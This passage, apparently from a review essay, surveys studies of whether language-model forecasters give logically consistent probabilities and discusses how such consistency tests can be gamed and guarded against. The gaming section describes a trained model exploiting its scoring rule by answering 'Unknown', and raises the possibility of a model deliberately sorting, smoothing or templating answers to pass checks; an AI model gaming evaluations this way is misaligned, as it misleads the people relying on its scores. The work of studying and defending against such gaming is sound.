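Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran the closest thing so far to a nested-question test as part of *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They started with ten questions from ForecastBench and asked the models about six nested events for each. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, none of which was among the strongest models by late 2026. The models answered the questions once in separate conversations and once all in the same conversation.

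In separate conversations, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It also gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90% chance that it would close below $140. Qwen gave a 30% chance of a close below $140 and a 60% chance of one below $130.

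The researchers also tested whether the models gave the same answer to two wordings of a question and whether their probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to 100%. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were asked in a single conversation, violations fell to three of the 30 cases for Gemini and one for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but don't carry a shared set of beliefs from one conversation to the next.

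The violation rate above 50% is not directly comparable with o1-mini's 18% or 27%, because the two studies counted violations differently. Paleka and colleagues counted pairs and ignored small reversals. Filbry and colleagues counted a whole set of six answers as a violation if any two were out of order, by any amount. Under that rule, a model could order most pairs correctly and still fail on most sets. Six answers have five neighbouring pairs, so if each pair had an independent 13% chance of being reversed, about half of the sets would contain at least one reversal.

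The strict rule can also count random noise as contradiction. Six answers that varied at random around 30%, with no ties, would be in perfect order only once in 720 attempts on average. Wording alone can shift answers too, as when Gemini gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but 10% when the study asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures". A ten-point reversal on Nvidia's share price is not much larger than that seven-point difference, but the 20-point reversal on the Donbas is harder to attribute to noise or wording.

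Filbry and colleagues deliberately recorded only whether a violation occurred, not how large it was. A model that gave 30% for all six events would have had no violations. The nested examples they print all vary a threshold rather than a deadline. The study is good evidence that answers given in separate conversations are often out of order, but it doesn't show whether correctly ordered answers were far enough apart.

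*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes applying the order rule to a model's confidence in its own answers about facts, rather than about future events. It uses two-step questions, such as naming the mayor of the city where a certain author was born. A model should be no more confident in its answer to that question than in naming the mayor when given the city, because the longer question includes the shorter one.

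### When the evidence changes instead of the event

Cho and Koshiyama also ran two tests of whether models put probabilities in the right order. One used nested events to test the conjunction rule, which says that "A and B" cannot be more likely than A. Five recent models broke the rule in at most 10% of cases. The other was the task mentioned earlier, in which the event stayed the same while the evidence changed in four steps. There, the same models moved their probabilities in the wrong direction in 27% to 47% of cases.

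The difference may come partly from the number of steps, since a sequence of four answers has more chances to go wrong than a pair. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training corrects one-step errors more easily than it teaches models to update steadily over a sequence. Unlike with nested events, logic alone doesn't decide which of two pieces of evidence is stronger, so some of the apparent reversals may be reasonable disagreements with the people who wrote the questions.

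The study also found that adding one sentence to a scenario, such as that a company's founder has ten years of industry experience or has never run a start-up, changed the models' answers. The gap between the favourable and unfavourable versions averaged 20.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet, so these models were not giving a fixed number regardless of the details. The study can't show whether the answers changed by the right amount, because the scenarios were invented and had no outcomes.

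### Possible but implausible forecasts

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, reports in its 2026 analysis *The best forecasters agree with themselves* that newer systems rarely make outright logical errors. Each agent is a language model that researches a question for several minutes and reads dozens of pages from a frozen copy of the web before giving a probability. Nine agents answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions from May and June 2026, whose outcomes were already known.

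FutureSearch looked for forecasts that are logically consistent but implausible together. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These are consistent because invading Austria is one way to invade a European country, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. But they imply that if Russia did invade another European country, the chance that Austria was among its targets would be 7/8, or about 88%, even though several other countries are much more likely targets. FutureSearch suggests raising the 8% a little and lowering the 7% a lot.

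The two forecasts form a nested pair with too small a gap, like the 30% and 29% that the measles forecaster gave for more than 100 and more than 200 cases. An order check would miss this problem, and noticing it takes some knowledge of the world, so FutureSearch used another language model to review the forecasts. The reviewer went through the questions in date order, grouped them by theme and revised forecasts that didn't fit together. An agent's score is the average number of percentage points by which the reviewer changed its forecasts.

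The agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision, 0.96 points per question, and was the most accurate. The one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, 2.04 points, and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Consistency also separated the agents slightly better than accuracy did, with statistically significant differences between 26 of the 36 possible pairs, compared with 22 for Brier scores.

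This measure can detect low sensitivity, which order checks can't, but the same score also includes every other kind of implausibility. A score of 2.04 doesn't show whether an agent ignored deadlines, overrated Austria's danger or held incompatible views about interest rates. FutureSearch also didn't systematically ask about the same event with different deadlines.

The score also depends on the reviewer's own opinions. FutureSearch says that an agent that always answered 50% would be perfectly consistent but useless, so the measure works only if each forecast is reasonable by itself. A sensible reviewer might well object to a 50% chance that Russia invades Austria, but it would be using its own knowledge to do so, and the score would then partly measure how far the agent's forecasts are from the reviewer's.

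FutureSearch found that the revised forecasts had better Brier scores for all nine agents, though the improvement was statistically significant for only four. The gains ranged from 0.0003 for Opus 5 to 0.0031 for Sonnet 5, and agents that needed more revision generally gained more. Perhaps the agents already had the relevant information and the reviewer helped them use it consistently, or perhaps the reviewer just contributed a second opinion. As a control, the reviewer could revise each forecast without seeing any related ones. If accuracy improved just as much, consistency would not be the reason for the gains.

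The next table compares what the five studies with results measured.

| Study | What changed between questions | Order | Size of change | Comparison with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues | Year, for quantities | Yes | No | No |
| Paleka and colleagues | Many logical relations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cho and Koshiyama | Added conditions or evidence | Yes | For one added sentence | No |
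| Filbry and colleagues | Six nested events | Yes | No | No |
| FutureSearch | Questions grouped by theme | Through a reviewer | Through a reviewer | Yes |

None of these tests measured how far a model's probability moves between, say, a one-year and a ten-year deadline, or whether it moves differently for different events. Current models' sensitivity to deadlines is therefore still largely unknown.

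### Does consistency predict accuracy?

If consistent forecasters are usually accurate, a tester could use consistency to rank models today on questions about 2040. Three of the studies, by Paleka and colleagues, FutureSearch, and Andrews and Sarkar, found a link between consistency and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 across 15 models. None of these results shows that consistency by itself makes forecasts accurate.

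These correlations all come from small numbers of forecasters. Paleka and colleagues describe 15, but they left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, so at most 14 remained. With 14 forecasters, the correlation of 0.51 for the implication check has a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.82, so there might be no relationship. The interval for the conditional check's correlation of 0.92 runs from about 0.76 to 0.98. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat the forecasters as independent, although several were the same model with and without an instruction to reason first.

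FutureSearch's correlation depends heavily on two agents. Opus 5 came first on both measures and Sonnet 5 came last on both. Among the other seven, the rank correlation falls from 0.85 to about 0.68, which could easily be due to chance with so few agents. The measure clearly identified the best and worst agents, but whether it can rank the ones in between is much less certain, and that is where a developer choosing between similar systems would need it most.

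A second problem is that general ability may improve both consistency and accuracy. A more capable model is likely to be better at arithmetic, read questions more carefully and know more about the world. Consistency would then predict accuracy across models of differing ability, but it might not help to identify the more accurate of two equally capable models.

The MMLU results allow a rough test of whether general ability explains these correlations. If a check were related to Brier scores only through the ability that MMLU measures, its correlation with those scores could be no stronger than MMLU's own, which was 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The implication check's correlations of 0.51 and 0.21 are within those limits, so general ability could explain them entirely. The conditional check's correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 are well above the limits,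 so that check seems to capture something that MMLU misses, perhaps skill with probabilities. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were so few forecasters and one exam is a crude measure of ability.

A model that remembers the outcomes can also create a link between consistency and accuracy. Its answers will be close to 0% or 100% and nearly all correct, so its Brier score will be excellent. They will also be consistent, because things that happened cannot contradict one another. Andrews and Sarkar note that their measure of incoherence would be zero for a model that had memorised the stock returns. Several of their 15 models had training data that extended past the dates in the test, so leakage may have improved those models' accuracy scores.

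Leakage is a particular concern for Opus 5 because it has the best scores in FutureSearch's analysis and its training data ran to May 2026, closer to the test questions than any other agent's. FutureSearch looked for leakage by testing whether the model could recall outcomes, comparing questions by date and by how exposed they were, and reading records of the agent's work. It found none, but still calls Opus 5's result more provisional than the others. Having the reviewer work in date order prevents later questions from influencing earlier revisions, but the reviewer could still recall an outcome if its own training data were recent enough.

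Comparing a forecaster with itself avoids the problem of differences in general ability. In one such comparison, FutureSearch's revisions slightly improved accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. FutureSearch's reviewer could use its knowledge of the world, while Paleka and colleagues' adjustment used only the forecaster's own answers and the rules of probability. FutureSearch's gains may therefore have come more from the reviewer's knowledge than from consistency itself.

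Another approach is to compare one model's answers to different questions. Paleka and colleagues describe a way to generate related questions around a single forecast and measure how well the model's answers agree. A tester could then check whether forecasts that conflict with related ones are less accurate than the model's other forecasts. Difficult questions might produce both more conflict and more error, but users could still use the result to decide which forecasts to doubt.

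FutureSearch argues that its measure should work as well for 30-year questions as for 30-day ones because it doesn't need outcomes. The scores can be calculated for either, but the evidence that they predict accuracy comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months, where an agent can find recent news about most events. An agent can find less about 30-year questions, and could produce a plausible set of forecasts by applying the same hazard rate to every country. The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock collected from people are one of the few sources of evidence over such periods, and they don't clearly show whether the more accurate forecasters also adjusted better for time.

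## How the tests can be gamed, and what guards against it

A model can do well on ladders without knowing much about the events, even if nobody is trying to cheat. Training a model to raise a score strengthens whatever habits raise it, including habits unrelated to forecasting. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

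In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and to state its confidence, q, in each answer. A right answer earned 1 − (1 − q)² points and a wrong one lost q², so the model scored best on average by stating its confidence honestly. But if a guess has a 10% chance of being right, stating 10% earns only 0.01 points on average, barely more than the zero points for stating 0%. After training on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding an extra point for every right answer cut that to about 4%.

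Deliberate gaming differs from a habit left over from training because it requires someone who knows how the test works and chooses answers to pass it. That could be a developer, or perhaps the model itself. The scores may look the same in both cases, but a deliberate gamer can adapt to any safeguard they know about, while a habit won't change until the model is next trained.

### Four routes to a false pass

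| Route | What it satisfies | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| One hazard formula for every event | Order, arbitrage profit, horizon slope | Comparing different subjects |
| Sorting or smoothing answers when all rungs are visible | Order, arbitrage profit, sometimes the slope | Asking each rung in a separate session |
| Recognising a familiar ladder | All of these, even in separate sessions | New subjects, deadlines and wording |
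| Training on the checks themselves | The checks used in training | Other kinds of checks, and outcomes |

The invented formula forecaster used the first method, and only a comparison between countries exposed it. A forecaster that assigned each country an arbitrary hazard rate would pass that comparison too.

A hazard formula can also be good practice. AlphaBet, a forecasting agent that Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ALPHABET*, searches a news archive, reads articles and runs calculations before it answers. Its instructions suggest turning historical counts into a probability. If an event happened k times in n years and t years remain, the chance that it happens again in that time is

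1 − exp(−kt/n).

Here k/n estimates the hazard rate. A city with ten large earthquakes in the past century gets a 39% probability of another in the next five years, and a city with one gets 5%. The formula is the same for both, but the answers are informative because the rate comes from each city's own history.

The counts have to fit the event, though. If a country has adopted three new constitutions in a century, the formula gives a 6% chance of another within two years, even if a referendum on one is 18 months away. An event that has never happened gets 0% at every deadline, which makes the ladder flat. AlphaBet's instructions guard against some of this by telling the agent to calculate only with numbers it found in its research, and to treat the result as one piece of evidence that depends on its assumptions. A tester who can read the agent's working can check where the counts came from,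 which is often a quicker way to spot a template than examining the answers.

Training improved AlphaBet's accuracy, but Ye and colleagues did not test the formula separately. Half of the forecasts in their main test were for questions that closed within about six days, so the results provide little information about deadlines years away.

The second way to game the tests is to sort the answers, which any model can do if it sees the whole ladder. The disordered forecaster in the constitution example answered 35%, 25%, 40% and 30% for one, two, five and ten years. Sorting these into 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% removes the reversed pairs and the arbitrage profit. It also raises the horizon slope from 0.01 to 0.24, so random variation looks like a response to the deadline.

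Smoothing can even produce coherent answers from a forecaster with no stable estimate. Suppose the same forecaster keeps its one-year answer of 35% and works out the others from a constant hazard rate, which gives 99% for ten years. If it keeps its ten-year answer of 30% instead, it gives 3.5% for one year. Both sets of answers have a slope of exactly 1, yet their one-year answers differ by a factor of ten. So the near-zero incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar found in joint answers doesn't show that the model had a stable estimate. A tester can check for one by repeating the joint question in several orders and seeing whether the probabilities depend on which time horizon comes first.

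Asking each question in a separate session prevents a model from sorting its answers, but the model could still recognise the test. If a well-known ladder always asks about one, two, five and ten years, a model could learn from examples on the web which number usually goes with each deadline. Its answers would then be in the right order even though it gave each one separately. Nobody seems to have measured whether models do this with ladders.

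### Repairing answers to pass a check

Paleka and colleagues openly tried the fourth route to see whether making a forecaster more consistent would also make it more accurate. Their ArbitrageForecaster adjusts a model's answers without retraining the model. To forecast an event, it writes a related question, such as whether the event will fail to happen, asks the model both questions, and moves the two answers to values that a bettor can't exploit. If the model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, the adjusted forecast for the event is about 55%.

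Repairing the forecaster's answers once does not make them consistent. Suppose a model gives 50%, 60% and 70% to three successive paraphrases of a question. Averaging each answer with the next gives about 55% for the first paraphrase and 65% for the second, which still disagree. The researchers therefore repeated the repair on the repaired answers, up to four times. Doing this with all ten of their checks would have taken almost six million model calls per question and cost about $2,500, so they used only one or two checks at a time.

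The table shows the share of checks that GPT-4o-mini failed on news questions, before and after four rounds of repair. The last column is based on the rule that the probability of P must equal the weighted average of its probabilities given Q and given not-Q, applied to four related questions in turn.

| Check | Original | Repaired on opposites | Repaired on paraphrases | Repaired on both | Repaired on weighted averages |
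|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite sum to 1 | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% | 53% |
| Two wordings get the same answer | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% | 18% |
| P equals its weighted average | 27% | 25% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| Implication | 10% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| "P and Q" lies within its logical limits | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| Conditional probability | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

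Every repair worked on the check it targeted, but Paleka and colleagues conclude that neither accuracy nor the other checks improved reliably. The repair for opposites more than tripled the failures on "P and Q" and made the forecasts less accurate. Two of the other repairs improved accuracy slightly, perhaps because they averaged several answers to similar questions.

The implication row matters most for ladders. None of the four repairs targeted that check, but all four reduced its failures, while the Brier score got worse under two of them and better under the other two. A tester who saw only that there were fewer reversed pairs could not have told whether the Brier score had improved or worsened.

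The repair on opposites may have pulled the answers closer together. It increased failures on all three checks that a model would fail by answering 50% to every question, and reduced them on five of the seven that such a model would pass. Closer answers don't explain the jump in failures on "P and Q", which is one of those seven, so the repair must have done other damage. For example, the model may have misjudged the opposites of combined questions.

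### Training on outcomes instead

Chandak and colleagues instead trained their model, OpenForecaster-8B, with rewards based on actual outcomes and no consistency checks. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and trained it on about 52,000 questions that other models had written from news articles, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The trained model was more accurate, and on 302 new questions it got a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

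Chandak and colleagues then ran the model, before and after training, on the public set of checks about events up to 2028. The last column uses the alternative measure that allows for noise.

| Check | Average arbitrage before | After | Change | Change in the noise-adjusted measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| "P and Q" lies within its logical limits | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
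| Conditional probability | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| Event and its opposite sum to 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

The paper's main text gives larger overall improvements of 44% and 19%, which don't match these detailed results.

Better forecasting therefore came with far fewer implication violations, but it didn't make the model consistent in general. An overall drop in its probabilities could explain part of the pattern. If a model lowers its answers for an event and its opposite from 45% and 50% to 30% and 35%, their sum falls from 95% to 65%, further from the required 100%. But scaling down two nested answers also shrinks any reversal between them. The researchers could easily check this explanation by seeing whether the sums fell below 100%, but they don't report it.

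Implication violations fell sharply both in this experiment, where accuracy improved, and in the repair on opposites, where accuracy got worse. This is a good reason not to train on the score alone. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that arbitrage profit could serve as a reward for sets of answers, since a computer can calculate it exactly. But a model could get the full reward by giving the same distribution for every stock on every day, so developers would also need to reward accuracy.

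### What a forecaster can pass without knowledge

That fixed distribution shows a limit of every coherence test. Any rising ladder of probabilities fits some distribution, so a forecaster could pass by sorting four random numbers.

Checking forecasts against outcomes helps prevent gaming, but a forecaster can still pass many such tests without knowing anything about the subject. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example. A tester compares a forecaster's average stated chance of rain with the share of days on which it rains. The forecaster keeps a running total of the forecasts minus the outcomes, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. They say 50% when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative and 0% when it is positive. From the end of the first day, the total is always 0.5 or −0.5, whether or not it rains. After 100 days, the average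 forecast differs from the share of rainy days by only half a percentage point.

A calibration test is harder to game, because the observed frequency must match each stated probability separately. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that an ignorant forecaster can still pass it. The proof assumes that the forecaster gives one forecast at a time, sees each outcome before giving the next, and can choose forecasts partly at random. Each outcome may depend on everything that happened earlier, but not on the random choice made for that forecast. Under these conditions, some method becomes calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of outcomes.

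The randomness is essential. If an opponent could work out each forecast in advance, they could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecaster would never be calibrated.

A later review, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), explains the result as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the opponent had to announce the probabilities they would use, the forecaster could copy them, rounded to the nearest percentage point, and be well calibrated over enough days. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player who could guarantee a result after hearing the opponent's plan can also guarantee it without hearing the plan, as long as both sides can randomise. So some random mix of forecasting methods works against any weather.

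Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended this result from calibration to a class of tests. Each test uses only the forecasts and outcomes and gives its verdict after a finite number of periods. It must also give a forecaster who reports the true probabilities at least a 95% chance, say, of passing, whatever process produces the outcomes. For every such test, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the process can choose forecasts at random in a way that has at least the same chance of passing on any sequence of outcomes.

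Olszewski and Sandroni show that the problem remains even with unlimited data if the tester only compares past forecasts with past outcomes. A tester can do better by requiring a complete theory in advance, including what the forecaster would predict after every possible sequence of outcomes. But such a test avoids Sandroni's result only if it has no guaranteed finishing date, which makes it of little use to someone choosing a model.

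These theorems prove that ways of passing exist, but not that any language model uses one, and the methods can be very hard to compute. A model answering a ladder also sees no outcomes between its answers, so it can't correct its errors as the rain forecaster did. But this doesn't restore the tester's guarantee. In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) describes a version in which the forecaster commits to all the forecasts at the start, and the same limit applies to any finite test that must accept the truth, whatever it is.

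A tester can guard against gaming by making assumptions about the world. For example, the tester might assume that earthquakes in distant cities are independent, and that each city is either active, with a 41% chance of a large earthquake within five years, or quiet, with a 5% chance. Pomatto shows that a test can work under such assumptions if an uninformed mixture of the allowed possibilities is clearly different from each of them. The tester uses that mixture as a benchmark and passes only forecasters who gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did.

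Suppose the benchmark gives each of 40 cities a 23% chance of an earthquake because it can't tell active cities from quiet ones. An informed forecaster gives 41% to each of the 20 active cities and 5% to each of the 20 quiet ones. If earthquakes strike eight active cities and one quiet one, the informed forecaster gave this outcome about 49 times the probability that the benchmark did. A forecaster who says 23% for every city ties with the benchmark, and one who labels cities "active" or "quiet" at random will usually do much worse than the benchmark.

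The assumptions must also limit which forecasts are allowed. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible patterns of outcomes. A forecaster could copy the benchmark, pick one pattern at random, give it zero probability and raise all the others slightly. The resulting forecast beats the benchmark unless that one pattern occurs. Pomatto's test rejects such forecasts because they don't fit any allowed description of the world.

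Because a forecaster can always achieve good calibration, Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend using the Brier score instead to identify expertise.

### Safeguards and their costs

The basic defence against sorting and smoothing is to ask each rung's question in a fresh session. A four-rung ladder then takes four sessions instead of one, and an agent that researches its answers has to repeat the research each time. Andrews and Sarkar's study took 365,100 requests for only 100 stock-days. The tester also has to switch off any memory that carries over between sessions. One version of AlphaBet keeps a notebook of its probabilities and evidence from one forecast date to the next. If an agent like this carried its notes from rung to rung, it could still sort or smooth its answers.

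Unpublished ladders are harder to recognize, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. The company that runs a commercial model also receives every question the tester sends. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set after using it and write a new one for the next test. In their review, Foster and Vohra point out that secrecy doesn't defeat Sandroni's theorem, because a forecaster can treat an unknown test as a random choice among known ones. In practice, though, the forecaster needs a fair idea of which tests are likely, and varying the templates and deadlines makes them harder to guess.

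A tester can detect a formula using only one subject by setting uneven deadlines around a scheduled date. In this invented example, a referendum on a proposal is scheduled for 15 May. On 1 January, the tester asks whether voters will have approved the proposal by each of three deadlines, then asks again in new sessions, adding that the government has postponed the vote to September.

| Forecaster | By 14 May | By 17 May | By 31 December |
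|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the date | 0% | 40% | 41% |
| Constant hazard rate | 17% | 17% | 40% |
| Knows the date, told of the postponement | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Constant hazard rate, told of the postponement | 17% | 17% | 40% |

The informed answer jumps by 40 points in three days, while the formula's answer barely changes. News of the postponement should change only the middle answer, so a model that lowers all three because the news sounds bad will also stand out.

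Both versions have drawbacks. Many important events have no scheduled date, and a model may have learned its facts before anyone set a date. If the tester supplies the date, the test shows whether the model can use information it has just read, rather than what it already knew. Invented news can conflict with what an agent finds on the web, and the tester also needs a control in which the added news has no bearing on the vote.

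Testers can use subjects with known and different hazard rates to detect, without waiting for outcomes, whether a model applies the same formula to every subject or uses probabilities as arbitrary labels. Earthquake records and life tables are good sources because the tester can work out roughly what the answers should be. But a model is also most likely to have learned about well-documented subjects. Good answers to nested questions about earthquakes near Tokyo don't show that the model can judge the risk of a coup, for which no one has a comparable table.

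Held-out checks use kinds of questions that played no part in training or tuning. ArbitrageForecaster's repair on opposites improved the targeted check but made "P and Q" much worse, which a held-out check would have exposed. For a deadline ladder, the tester could hold back the question about years six to ten alone, or ask whether the city will go ten years without an earthquake. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random, or having a second model look for checks that the first is likely to fail. The second method finds weaknesses quickly but makes them look more common than they are. Any held-out check loses its value once developers train on it.

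Scoring against outcomes is the only safeguard that works for subjects whose rates nobody knows. The tester should save the answers with their dates and the exact version of the model, then score them against an uninformed benchmark as the deadlines pass. Short deadlines give results sooner, but the evidence is weaker when events are rare. In the example with 40 cities, suppose the annual chance is 10% in active cities and 1% in quiet ones. After one year, the informed forecaster would typically have given the outcomes only about 2.5 times the probability that the benchmark did. After five years, the ratio would be roughly 50. To get evidence that strong in one year, the tester would need about 180 cities.
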